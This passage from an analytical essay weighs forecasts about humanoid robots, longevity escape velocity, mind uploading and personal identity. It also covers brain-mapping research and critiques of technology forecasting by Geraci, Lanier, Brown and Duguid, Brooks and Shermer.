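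He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investors, so he has a financial interest in the question, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

The match experiment shows that touch helps people who have always relied on it, but not that a machine has to work the same way. One reader pointed out that Kim Stenger, a woman born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity differs greatly from other people's and that she couldn't do most factory jobs unless somebody reorganised them. Another reader observed that sceptics once said language models could never master language without experiencing the things words refer to. That is a strong parallel, though the same reader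 admitted that no collection of data on handling objects compares with the text on the internet.

Stronger evidence against Brooks came that December. His colleague Benjie Holson had proposed a "robot Olympics" of fifteen chores that any eight-year-old can do, and Brooks had cited it to show how far robots had to go. The company Physical Intelligence then trained its robots on some of the chores. The robots had cameras and simple two-fingered grippers but no touch sensors, and they used a key and washed a greasy frying pan, though not on every attempt. Denain and Rivière cite the company's precise work with simple grippers as an example of software making up for limited hardware.

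These results weaken the claim that robots can't learn such skills without touch. Much of Brooks's case still stands, though, because the company trained its robots for each chore separately, and a humanoid that replaces a worker has to cope with whatever comes up. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that a product takes longer.

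Binder would reply that robots don't need human hands. People who have lost an arm can farm and weld with a split hook that can't feel anything, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. He argues that the hardware is good enough once AI can control it, and that factories can redesign their work to suit machines. Brooks expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, many with wheels, grippers or a third arm, which people will still call humanoids. So Brooks's objection is much stronger against Musk's plan for a machine that steps into any human job than against a robot economy in which jobs are first reorganised. Binder's growth rates for a fully automated economy don't include the time this reorganisation would take.

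Some jobs, such as caring for old people, leave little to reorganise around robots. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks reports that he still knows of no solid demonstration of a robot helping an old person out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet. He also hasn't seen one find its way around an ordinary cluttered home, even in a laboratory test. As populations age, this care will take up more human hours and could become one of the largest tasks left to people after robots have taken the factory work.

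## Whether machines could make people immortal

The salvation scenario also promises that people will be able to avoid death. Forecasters have proposed at least four ways to do it:

- Medicine, speeded up by AI, will slow or reverse ageing in the bodies people already have.
- People will swap worn-out parts of the body for machinery, which is the merger that Brooks expected.
- A computer or robot will run a copy of the mind, which is mind uploading.
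- Robots will carry on in our place, as children do after their parents die.

Suppose someone alive today hopes to live until 2200. Slower ageing or replacement organs would fulfil that hope, because the same brain would go on living. Philosophers disagree about whether uploading would keep them alive or only create someone very like them. Robot "children" would not keep them alive, whatever those robots achieved.

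### Longevity escape velocity

A treatment for ageing would only have to keep people alive until a better one arrived. The theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase "longevity escape velocity" for this idea in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025). In *Escape Velocity* (2004), de Grey recounts that the biologist David Sinclair had tried to calm fears of endless life by suggesting that medicine could lengthen life by only about 30 percent. The bioethicist Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones. De Grey agreed with Kass and took encouragement from his reply.

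Medicine reaches escape velocity when it adds more than one year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Newsbomb's *Μπορεί οι σημερινοί κάτω των 50 να ζήσουν πολύ περισσότερο* gives the example of someone with 30 years left. A year passes, but new treatments add two, so the person now has 31.

Most people would need to gain slightly less than a full year of life expectancy each year to keep pace with ageing. Channel 24's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* quotes an official American table that gives a 60-year-old man another 21.79 years on average and a 61-year-old man another 21.04. His remaining life expectancy falls by only 0.75 years over that year because he has outlived the men who died during it.

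Over 19 months, Kurzweil pushed back his predicted date for the threshold by about three years. In March 2024 he said 2029, according to Ta Nea's *Κορυφαίος μελλοντολόγος προβλέπει* (2026). In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he said "roughly 2032" and expected the people most diligent about their health to benefit first, according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

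He expects AI to generate and test millions of possible treatments, and then try them on simulated patients instead of real ones. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* quotes him as saying this will be happening by 2030. His favourite precedent is the Covid vaccine, which he says took two days to design and ten months to develop.

The vaccine is a better argument against him. If the design took two days, nearly all of the ten months went on other work, mainly testing the vaccine on people and manufacturing it. A drug for ageing would take far longer to test. To show that it adds 20 years of life, researchers would have to find out whether the people who take it live 20 years longer. Simulated patients would shorten the wait only if they aged as real people do, and researchers would need decades of data from real patients to check that.

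Staying at the threshold is also harder than reaching it. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. To keep a person's risk from rising, medicine would have to halve the risk at every age every eight years. After 40 years of this, an 80-year-old would face one thirty-second of the risk that an 80-year-old faces today. Medicine would need a series of great discoveries, each arriving on time.

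### What the death statistics show

S. Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, argued in 1990 that life expectancy was unlikely to pass 85. In October 2024 he and three colleagues checked the forecast in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*. They used death rates from 1990 to 2019 for Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*). They defined radical life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, a rate rich countries had achieved for much of the twentieth century.

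Life expectancy in these places, excluding the United States, rose by an average of six and a half years over the period, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. That is about 0.22 years per year, and the gains were slowing in most of the countries. The exceptions were South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made most of their progress in the previous 25 years. Kurzweil says research already gives people back about four months for each year they live, but these populations gained less than three months a year.

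Each further year of life expectancy would be harder to gain. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require cutting their death rates from all causes by 20.3 percent, while raising men's from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5 percent cut. A life expectancy of 110 would require cures for most of the main causes of death. At current rates, only 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys in the ten populations will reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, the figures are 12.8 and 4.4 percent. Olshansky and his colleagues also calculated that if radical life extension had happened in Japan, about one Japanese woman in five would live past 120, and 6 percent would reach 150.

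De Grey did not dispute the data but called the title appalling. He thought the paper showed, as others had for decades, that lifespans will rise by at most another decade without breakthroughs against ageing, but then called such breakthroughs implausible without giving a reason. Mark Hamalainen, who campaigns for extreme life extension, similarly thought the paper had assessed only what present research methods can achieve. The biologist Steven Austad found the work compelling about the recent past, but it didn't change his mind about the future. In 2000 he had bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 was already alive. Both men had agreed from the start that nobody would reach 150 without a breakthrough.

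De Grey is right about the title, and Olshansky concedes most of the point. He describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and thinks research on ageing could break through it. Statistics from a period when nobody could treat ageing can't show what would happen if somebody could, but they do show that ordinary medicine is not approaching escape velocity. Kurzweil therefore can't reach his date by extending a trend. Channel 24 reports that Olshansky, speaking to Popular Mechanics in 2026, dismissed escape velocity as a kind of voodoo demography.

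A 2025 study of 23 rich countries supports him by a different method. José Andrade, Carlo Giovanni Camarda and Héctor Pifarré i Arolas followed people born in the same year instead of combining the death rates of one calendar year. No generation born after 1939 will live to 100 on average, according to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research reveals longevity gains slowing, life expectancy of 100 unlikely*. Between 1900 and 1938, each generation could expect to live about five and a half months longer than the one born a year earlier. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the gain fell to two and a half to three and a half months, according to Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly*. The earlier gains came largely from preventing deaths among infants and children, which are now so rare that preventing more would add little.

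The case for a breakthrough therefore rests on laboratory biology. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's life, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, and researchers have lengthened the lives of other animals by clearing out damaged cells or partly resetting cells to a younger state. The results in people are much weaker. In a trial called CALERIE, two years of eating less slowed one DNA-based measure of ageing by 2 to 3 percent, Newsbomb reports, and two other measures didn't improve significantly. A human trial of cell resetting began in 2026, but it treats damaged optic nerves and mainly tests safety. Resetting the whole body would be much riskier, because cells reset too far can form tumours. Nobody has yet shown that any treatment stops ageing in people or even lengthens a healthy person's life.

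### Why an end to ageing would not end death

If all of this succeeded and people stopped ageing, they would be "medically immortal", a term of Bryan Appleyard's that *Should we treat aging as a disease?* quotes. Neither disease nor age could kill them, but they could still die if a lorry hit them.

If a person has a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, their average remaining life is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000 years. Their chance of surviving *t* years is 0.999<sup>*t*</sup>.

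| Years from now | Share still alive |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The assumed risk is realistic, since accidents, suicide and murder together kill a little under one in 1,000 Americans each year. Kurzweil accepts that escape velocity would not guarantee anyone eternal life, and he expects inventions such as driverless cars to make fatal accidents much rarer. Cutting the annual risk to 1 in 10,000 would raise the average lifespan to 10,000 years, but everyone would still die eventually.

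People would have a real chance of never dying only if their yearly risk of death kept falling for ever, and fell fast enough. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 a year and halved every century, it would add up to 0.1 over the first century, 0.05 over the second, and 0.2 over all of time. About 82 percent of people would then never die. No biological body could become that safe, which is one reason immortalists turn to machines.

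The averages also don't show who would get the treatment, so a country could reach escape velocity on average while most of its people aged and died as before. Even a known cure can fail to reach many of the people who need it. Doctors have known how to cure tuberculosis for decades, yet it still kills more people than almost any other infection.

### Replacing the body

Brooks's proposal to merge people with machines is the least mysterious, because surgeons already do it. In *The Robot Invasion Is Coming*, Brooks (2010) expected baby boomers like himself to want replacements for worn-out body parts, and predicted an "Augmented Olympics" for people with artificial limbs better than natural ones. In 2025 surgeons gave an Australian man a donor heart after he had lived for more than 100 days with a titanium one, mostly in hospital or at home nearby.

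New parts would lengthen life less than people might expect, because a body usually has several things going wrong at once. Someone with a new heart, kidneys and lungs would still have an old brain. Olshansky compares medicine for the old to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster the longer you play. Curing every cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, since most of the people it saved would soon die of something else.

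Kurzweil proposes extending the brain before it fails. He told an audience at MIT that in the 2030s nanobots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to computers elsewhere, and that by 2045 the combined intelligence would be a million times greater. If so, the living brain would supply only about a millionth of the total, but a person might care far more about losing that millionth than about keeping the rest. A scholar who dies doesn't live on in her library, even if it holds a million times as much as her memory did.

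### Moravec's surgeon

Moravec wanted to replace the brain as well. In *Mind Children* he imagined a robot surgeon operating on an awake patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of brain cells and writes a program that behaves as they do. The patient then gets a button that switches between the program and the living cells. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon leaves the program connected and removes the cells. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the patient is thinking entirely inside a computer. The surgeon then disconnects the old body, which dies, and connects the computer to a new body.

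*Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) describes a slower route to the same result. Ageing people first control distant robot bodies through a harness, then through wires to their nerves. Their own bodies wither until only a brain in a vat is left. Electronics replace the brain "bit by bit" as it fails, and in the end nothing biological remains.

The gradual method appeals to people because nobody seems to die at any point. But the patient's reports are weak evidence that he is still conscious. If the program copies everything the cells do, it also copies their part in making him say "I feel fine", so he would say it even if his consciousness were fading. John Searle described a patient who goes blind during such an operation and hears his own voice say that he can see. David Chalmers, who thinks a machine could be conscious, replied that this would leave an alert and rational person completely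 wrong about what he was experiencing, which is hard to believe. Chalmers's argument makes fading less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the button can't show whether it has happened.

### Three views of what makes you the same person

Whether the patient survives depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Three kinds of answer matter here.

On the bodily view, a person is a particular living body, or at least a particular living brain. The philosopher Eric Olson holds a version of this view in which each of us is an animal. A living body constantly replaces its atoms by eating and growing, but the surgeon removes living tissue and puts nothing living in its place. On this view, the person ceases to exist at some point in the operation, when the animal's brain is gone.

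On the psychological view, someone remains the same person through a chain of memories, intentions and character traits, each leading to the next. Derek Parfit developed this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). You may remember little from the age of five, but you remember being 20, and at 20 you remembered being ten, and so on back. The later states must be caused by the earlier ones. Parfit considered versions that require the normal cause, a working brain, and versions that accept any cause, such as a machine.

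On the pattern view, which Moravec held, a person is a pattern of information and activity, and survives on any machinery that can run it. "The rest is mere jelly," he wrote. This view is less strict than Parfit's because it doesn't require a causal link to your earlier life. If a brain exactly like yours formed by chance on another planet, it would have your pattern.

Now suppose the surgeon scans your whole brain at once, builds the copy and leaves you alive. You get up from the table and see a robot that remembers your childhood. Someone then proposes to shoot you, arguing that you have already survived as the robot. Most people would object, and their objection counts heavily against the pattern view. Moravec can answer that shooting you would destroy something, because you and the robot have had different experiences since the scan and so have become different people. But on his view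 you would lose only the few minutes since the scan, and to you the loss would feel much greater.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepts that a copy made while he was still around could hardly be him, and he prefers gradual replacement for that reason. But the surgeon could keep each slice of living brain as it came out and put the slices back together afterwards. There would then be two claimants again, one of them made of all your original cells, so gradual replacement is still copying, even if it is harder to notice.

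Parfit imagined surgeons dividing your brain and transplanting each half into a new body, with both halves carrying your memories and character. The two resulting people can't both be you, because they are different people. Yet if only one transplant had worked, you would have survived, and it would be odd if the success of the other killed you. Parfit drew the more radical conclusion that what matters is that somebody continues your memories and character, even if that person isn't you. He thought that dying while a copy lived on was about as good as ordinary survival.

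| What happens | Bodily view | Psychological view | Pattern view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing stops, or new organs keep the old brain alive | You survive | You survive | You survive |
| The surgeon replaces the brain in slices | You die | You survive, if a machine counts as a suitable cause | You survive |
| A machine copies the brain and destroys it | You die | You survive, on the same condition | You survive |
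| A machine copies the brain and leaves it alive | You are the original | Both continue your life, if a machine counts | Both are you at first |
| Robots outlive humanity | You die | You die | You die |

Parfit's view also raises a problem for immortalists. He distinguished the direct links between a person at two different times from the long chain those links form, which may stretch over centuries. Suppose a person replaces 5 percent of their remaining original memories and traits each year. After 50 years about 8 percent are left, and after 100 years well under 1 percent. The chain is unbroken, but almost no direct links remain between its two ends. This would apply to somebody who lived 1,000 years in a healthy body, and much more to Moravec's uploaded minds. Moravec expected them to compete with artificial intelligences built for life inside computers, and to keep up by buying replacements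 for their slow ways of thinking. In the end, he wrote, such a mind "would be hardly human: it will have become an AI."

The competition could also kill uploaded minds, which would need storage and computing power. Moravec expected those that couldn't pay for these to shrink, merge or disappear. Backups would protect them from accidents. If three copies each had an independent 1 percent chance of being lost in any year, all three would be lost in the same year only about once in a million years. But if one company ran all three, its bankruptcy could destroy them together. On the bodily view, even an upload that survived would not be you.

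Moravec was comfortable enough with copying people to suggest a compromise for those who wanted to leave Earth as machines. One copy might go and another might stay, "psychologically modified to prefer staying". This is meant to make both copies happy, but the person who wanted immortality in space has, at best, an even chance of waking up on Earth with that wish removed.

### Bringsjord's question

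Bringsjord asked whether readers in good health would accept an offer to be downloaded into a machine, leaving their bodies behind. He expected them to refuse. He wrote that only a complete description, from the outside, of what it feels like to be him could reassure him, and many philosophers think such a description is impossible. He knew that Parfit's view seems to allow downloading, but he thought this was irrelevant because he was asking what readers would do.

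Refusing a download shows that the reader has doubts, which someone who really believed Moravec would not have, but it doesn't show that downloading kills. Suppose a healthy person expects another 40 years of ordinary life and thinks a download has a 10 percent chance of preserving them for 1,000 years. Accepting now gives 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 expected years, and never accepting gives 40. Waiting until the last year of life to accept gives 39 + 100 = 139. Someone who counted only years would therefore refuse today but plan to accept later.

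Bringsjord admitted that you might try the download out of desperation if an atom bomb were about to go off under your feet. A dying person will accept a treatment even if it has a very small chance of success. Whether the copy is the same person doesn't depend on a healthy reader's refusal or a desperate reader's consent.

### Wiring maps and working brains

People who would be content with a copy would still need a map of their brain's connections, called a connectome, and then an emulation, a computer model that does what the brain did. Researchers have become very good at mapping but are still far behind on emulation.

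Brooks (2017) advised anyone counting on an upload to "hold off on dying for another couple of centuries." His example was *C. elegans*, a worm a millimetre long with 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections. Biologists had known its full wiring for about 30 years, and hundreds of people had studied it. Yet OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal from the bottom up, reckoned that it was not yet halfway there.

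Later work on the worm has helped to explain the difficulty. In 2023 researchers at Princeton stimulated its neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch, and a wiring map leaves these out. Kurzweil, in his old dispute with Brooks, thought the brain's chemistry was easier to model than its neurons. He may still be right, but researchers have to measure the chemistry first. The modelling has improved since Brooks wrote. In 2024 a team in China connected a model of 136 worm neurons to a simulated body, and the virtual worm zigzagged towards food, though the team had to tune the connection strengths to make the model behave like a living worm.

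The fruit fly is the largest success so far. In October 2024 an international group called FlyWire published a wiring map of an adult female's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In 2025 other groups released maps that also included the nerve cord, roughly a fly's equivalent of the spinal cord. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the brain map into a simple simulation in which every neuron follows the same electrical rules. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted several of the neurons that make a fly feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of this kind steering a simulated fly that walked, groomed and ate, though separate control programs handled much of the leg movement.

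These results show that wiring alone can predict more than people expected from the worm, but the simulated fly is still far from an upload. It doesn't learn, has no hormones and gets hungry only if somebody sets it to. Nobody could check whether it remembers anything from the life of the fly whose wiring was mapped, and memory is what a person would want to keep.

In mice, the maps cover only part of the brain. In April 2025 a project called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of its brain, containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. While the mouse was alive, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of its neurons as it watched films. One of the teams also trained a neural network on recordings from several mice, which predicted quite accurately how neurons would respond to new films. The network learned from the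 recorded activity and didn't need the wiring map. The researchers still have to combine the network with the map, which doesn't itself simulate neural activity.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was. In November 2025 American and Japanese researchers used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons. But they filled in its connections from average data on many mice, while uploading a person would require a model of that particular person's brain.

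A human brain is about a million times larger than the pieces researchers have mapped. In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1.4 petabytes of data (1.4 million gigabytes). At that resolution, a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 1.7 million petabytes. To make the mouse map, researchers cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each far thinner than a hair. An upload made this way would begin with the patient's death, unlike the gentle surgery Moravec described, so the method also matters to anyone who holds the bodily view.

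### Robots as heirs

Moravec thought that even if people die before any of this works, humanity would live on in intelligent robots, which he called our "mind children". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) wrote that, depending on your point of view, humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or escaped its limits and turned itself into something new.

If the robots are humanity's successors, humanity ends, but if they are humanity transformed, nobody has lost anything. Moravec has some grounds for the second description. People would build the robots, teach them and pass on their science and much of their law, and he saw no reason why minds that had once been human should stop being decent. Most parents take comfort in knowing that their children will outlive them, and adoptive parents do so without sharing any genes.

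But parents who take comfort in their children don't expect to escape death through them. A child isn't the same person as its parent on any of the three views of identity, and a robot that shares your culture has even less of your memory and character than a copy would. Moravec's heirs can give people a reason to mind dying less, but they can't keep anyone from dying, so a salvation scenario that offers only heirs doesn't provide the immortality it promised.

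The comparison with children also leaves out how the parents die. Children usually inherit after their parents have grown old, and the parents don't die because their children succeeded. In Moravec's forecast, robot industries eventually price people out of the necessities of life, unless taxes hold the industries back.

It also matters what the heirs are like. If Searle is right that robots can't be conscious, a galaxy full of them would contain nobody to enjoy it. If they are conscious but care about nothing that people value, it is hard to see what of ours would survive besides equipment. Moravec could fairly reply that our own descendants in a million years might be just as strange to us, which suggests that strangeness alone isn't the objection. A lack of consciousness would still be one, since even a parent who accepts a very different child wants that child to have a life of some kind.

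Moravec also imagined that minds spread across the universe would occasionally reconstruct the human past from the traces it had left, and bring whole histories back to life inside their computers, "as humans once in a long while think of bacteria". On the pattern view, a perfect reconstruction of you would be you. But the pattern in a brain decays within hours of death, and most people leave behind only some photographs, a few messages and other people's memories, so even a vast mind would have to invent the rest.

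## How far the forecasters and their critics can be trusted

Kurzweil was 22 when his father died, and he has kept boxes of his father's papers, hoping a machine will one day use them to recreate him. Critics sometimes suggest that grief explains his forecast that death will become avoidable. Perhaps it does, but his grief isn't evidence about what medicine or computers will be able to do.

Critics attack a forecast in three main ways. Some argue that it is false, as Olshansky did about longevity escape velocity. Others argue that the reasoning is bad, as Bringsjord did when he objected to Kaczynski's argument about dependence on machines. Still others say that the forecaster has a personal motive for making it, such as a fear of death, a company to finance or a book to sell. Even if they are right about the motive, the forecast may still come true.

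A forecaster's motive matters when people have only her word to go on. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that humanoid robots will be common in homes by 2040, and an expert says they will be. If she would say this 90 percent of the time when it was true and 30 percent of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 percent. If she sells robots and would say it 90 percent of the time either way, your estimate should stay at 20 percent, because her forecast is then no evidence either way. You can check any reasons she gives without trusting her.

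### Religion, hope and fear

Geraci gives the most developed account of the forecasters' motives. *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares Moravec and Kurzweil to ancient Jewish and Christian writers who felt trapped in an evil world, expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, and believed that the faithful would live there in glorious new bodies. In the roboticists' version, frail bodies and slow brains trap people, evolution brings the new world, and people enter it as minds in machines. Geraci also argues that such promises help roboticists win prestige and research money. Brooks made a similar point more bluntly in a 2017 essay on AI predictions, calling belief in the singularity "techno religion" because it offers eternal life without a supernatural God.

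A scientific claim can resemble a religious one and still be true. When Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a tiny, dense beginning, the astronomer Fred Hoyle distrusted the theory partly because it looked like the biblical creation. Later observations supported Lemaître. Geraci's comparison is more useful as a guide to what needs checking than as evidence that the forecasts are false. Someone who unknowingly followed the religious pattern would tend to expect the change to be total and to come soon, and researchers can test the second expectation by looking at the dates forecasters give.

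The comparison also fits some forecasters much better than others. It closely fits Moravec, who describes minds leaving their bodies for the heavens, but hardly fits Binder, who uses government tables to calculate how fast factories could multiply.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal study how people imagine AI. For *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs.

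| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil every desire | Alienation: people no longer needing one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines that turn on their owners |

Cave and Dihal think control links each hope to its fear. For example, robot soldiers give their owner dominance, but he faces an uprising if he loses command of them. This link helps explain why the two forecasts are so appealing and why writers move easily between them. It doesn't show that either forecast is true, because people would have the same hopes and fears about a machine that nobody could ever build. A hope and its fear usually depend on the same ability, so evidence that the ability is far off counts against both. For instance,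 if robots can't do most jobs, they won't bring ease or obsolescence.

With Kate Coughlan, Cave and Dihal also asked 1,078 people in Britain about these eight ideas. Only the hope for an easier life produced more excitement than concern. These responses show what people want, but they aren't evidence of which future is more likely.

### Lanier on the believers

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, knew many of the forecasters personally and thought they shared an ideology. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, called it "cybernetic totalism" and divided it into six beliefs:

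1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter.
4. Something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity and culture.
5. Faster chips will make computers better in quality as well as in speed.
6. Computers will therefore soon take control of life and matter, perhaps around 2020.

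Lanier rejected all six, but he thought someone could accept the first five and still see a mistake in the last. He argued that its supporters reason about ideal computers, while real ones break for reasons people can't always trace. Real computers are also hard to improve, he said, because new software usually has to work with old software. In 2000 this was a good criticism of the supporters' reasoning, because faster chips had not made programs more reliable, as Joy also knew from his own work.

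Lanier wrote that people had shown no sign of being able to write software that could design its own successors. There is now some evidence that they can, which weakens his objection. Language models write working programs, and engineers use them to help build newer models. But the programs still contain errors, and people still direct much of the work, so Lanier's doubts about a smooth and rapid take-off remain reasonable.

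He also objected to Alan Turing's test, in which a computer passes if a judge can't tell it from a person. A pass could mean that the computer has become more like a person or that the judge has become less intelligent. Lanier's example was people who borrow money they don't need because it improves the credit ratings that simple programs calculate. They act stupidly, which makes the software seem smart. His objection is a good reason to distrust a machine that only impresses people in conversation, but it is much weaker when a machine produces something that others can check, such as a mathematical proof.

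Lanier went wrong when he speculated about Turing's motives. He wondered whether Turing had argued that machines could think because he wanted to escape his own sexuality and mortality. Lanier linked this wish to the hormone treatment that a court imposed on Turing for homosexuality, but Turing published his famous paper in 1950, two years before his arrest. Even if the dates had fitted, Turing's distress would not have been a flaw in his argument. Lanier also admitted that his own refusal to give computers the moral standing of people rested partly on faith.

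### Tunnel vision

In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a reply to Joy's essay, John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid thought that optimists and pessimists made the same mistake, which they called tunnel vision. A forecaster looks at a technology by itself, projects its progress in a straight line and then welcomes or fears the result. This leaves out everything people might do to redirect the technology.

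Their main example was nuclear power in the home. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, predicted that uranium-235 would soon heat and light people's houses. He said a reactor the size of a typewriter would power the family car, although most families would prefer to travel by nuclear rocket. He expected all this to produce a world without social classes, cities or nations. Langer admitted that nobody had worked any of this out, but said the remaining difficulties were "difficulties of detail".

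Brown and Duguid attribute the failure to factors Langer left out, including military interests, costs, protests, regulation and competition from coal and gas. But physics would have stopped the nuclear car anyway, because a reactor needs heavy shielding to protect people nearby from radiation. Robert Oppenheimer, Langer's colleague at Caltech, wrote in 1945 that cars and aeroplanes would not run on nuclear power. The example is therefore strong evidence against forecasting by simple projection, but weaker evidence that society can redirect a technology.

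Nuclear power stations are better evidence that society can hold back a technology, because engineers could build them and did. According to Brown and Duguid, experts were predicting as late as 1974 that the United States would have 4,000 by the end of the century. It had about 100. But the same science also produced thousands of nuclear weapons. Society held back the power stations more than the bombs, so the precedent offers little reassurance about machines that armies want.

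Brown and Duguid found the same mistake in Thomas Malthus, who feared population growth. He supposed that population could double every 25 years while the food supply grew by only a fixed amount. Over 200 years, or eight such periods, population would grow 2⁸ = 256 times and food only 1 + 8 = 9 times. In fact, population grew about sixfold between Malthus's time and 2000, and food production kept up. Farms became more productive, and people in cities had smaller families. The forecast also did harm, because it gave governments a reason to treat the poor harshly. Brown and Duguid worried that exaggerated fears of new technology might likewise persuade people to give up civil liberties.

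Later events have weakened their own favourite example of society's power. In 2001 genetically modified food seemed to be in retreat. European governments were restricting it and farmers were uprooting crops. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink and faced costs of hundreds of millions after it turned up in other grain. One supporter of the technology had declared it dead. But farmers grew modified crops on about 190 million hectares in 2019, up from about 44 million in 2000. Europe largely kept them out, but most of the Americas didn't. So society can slow a technology in one region without stopping it worldwide, and a robot that reproduced would need only one region to start in.

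Brown and Duguid also doubted that machines would rival people, because human intelligence depends on social life. They wrote that robots would remain a metaphor for society until the machines could do things like hold a debate, survive a committee meeting or reach an agreement among themselves. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language or common sense of a five-year-old. Software agents can now debate, divide up a job and negotiate, so by Brown and Duguid's own standard, they should be more worried than they were.

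They drew support from a poll at Humanoids 2000, a conference at MIT. Experts rated the possibility that robots "will eventually displace human beings" on a scale from zero to five, and their collective rating was zero. People who build robots have an obvious interest in reassuring the public, but that doesn't make them wrong. The bigger problem is the word "eventually", because it makes a rating of zero a claim that robots will never displace us, and nobody in the field knew enough to justify that certainty.

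Brown and Duguid ended with the hope that society would prove Joy wrong by acting on his warning. His prediction would then count as a failure, even though he had helped to prevent the disaster. Similarly, little went wrong when the year changed from 1999 to 2000, but programmers had spent years correcting software that might have failed, so the outcome doesn't show that the warnings were mistaken. To judge a warning fairly, we would need to know what would have happened if nobody had listened, and often we can't.

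### Brooks's seven errors

Brooks's 2017 essay is the most systematic list of bad reasoning about AI. Brooks describes seven errors:

1. People overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually. The US military nearly cancelled the GPS satellites several times before they became essential to aircraft, farms and power grids.
2. They treat future machines as magic, with no limits, so nobody can refute what they say.
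3. They assume that a machine that performs one task well has the general ability of a person who can do it.
4. They use words such as "learn" and "understand", which cover many different human abilities, for machines that have a sliver of one.
5. They assume that exponential growth will continue.
6. They imagine one astonishing machine in an otherwise unchanged world. The detective in *Blade Runner* rings an almost human robot from a pay phone.
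7. They expect physical machines to spread as fast as software.

Brooks illustrates the fifth error with the iPod music player. The storage that $400 would buy doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 164,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth stopped because customers could already carry all their music and no longer paid for more space. Exponential growth can also end at a physical limit, as with the shrinking of chip components, and what looks like exponential growth may not be exponential. Brooks thought the sudden success of modern machine learning was a single event that people had mistaken for a trend.

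That judgement was too hasty. AI systems kept improving rapidly for at least nine more years, and some of the essay's evidence no longer holds. Brooks wrote that a program that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Ordinary chatbots now answer such questions about a photograph. He also wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of classes, which stopped being true within a few years.

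Inferring general ability from one success is still an error, however, because a language model may solve a hard mathematical problem and then fail at something a child finds easy. Sceptics can make the opposite error and infer general inability from one failure. Brooks did so when he took the failures of 2017 as a sign of how far off such programs were.

A reader of the essay objected that the same arguments could dismiss global warming, since nobody had seen such rapid climate change before. Brooks answered that there was long-standing data for warming but none for superintelligent machines. He said that if people had to take every imaginable horror seriously, they would be too afraid to act. He is right that a forecaster must offer evidence. But data about a machine that nobody has built can only be indirect, and direct data might arrive too late to use.

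The science writer Michael Shermer offers a weaker argument for the same side in *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017). He observes that an AI catastrophe requires a long series of "ifs", any one of which could fail. He quotes the roboticist Alan Winfield, who lists five, from building a machine as intelligent as a person to failing to pull the plug. But the number of steps doesn't determine how likely the outcome is. If each step has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is about 3 percent.

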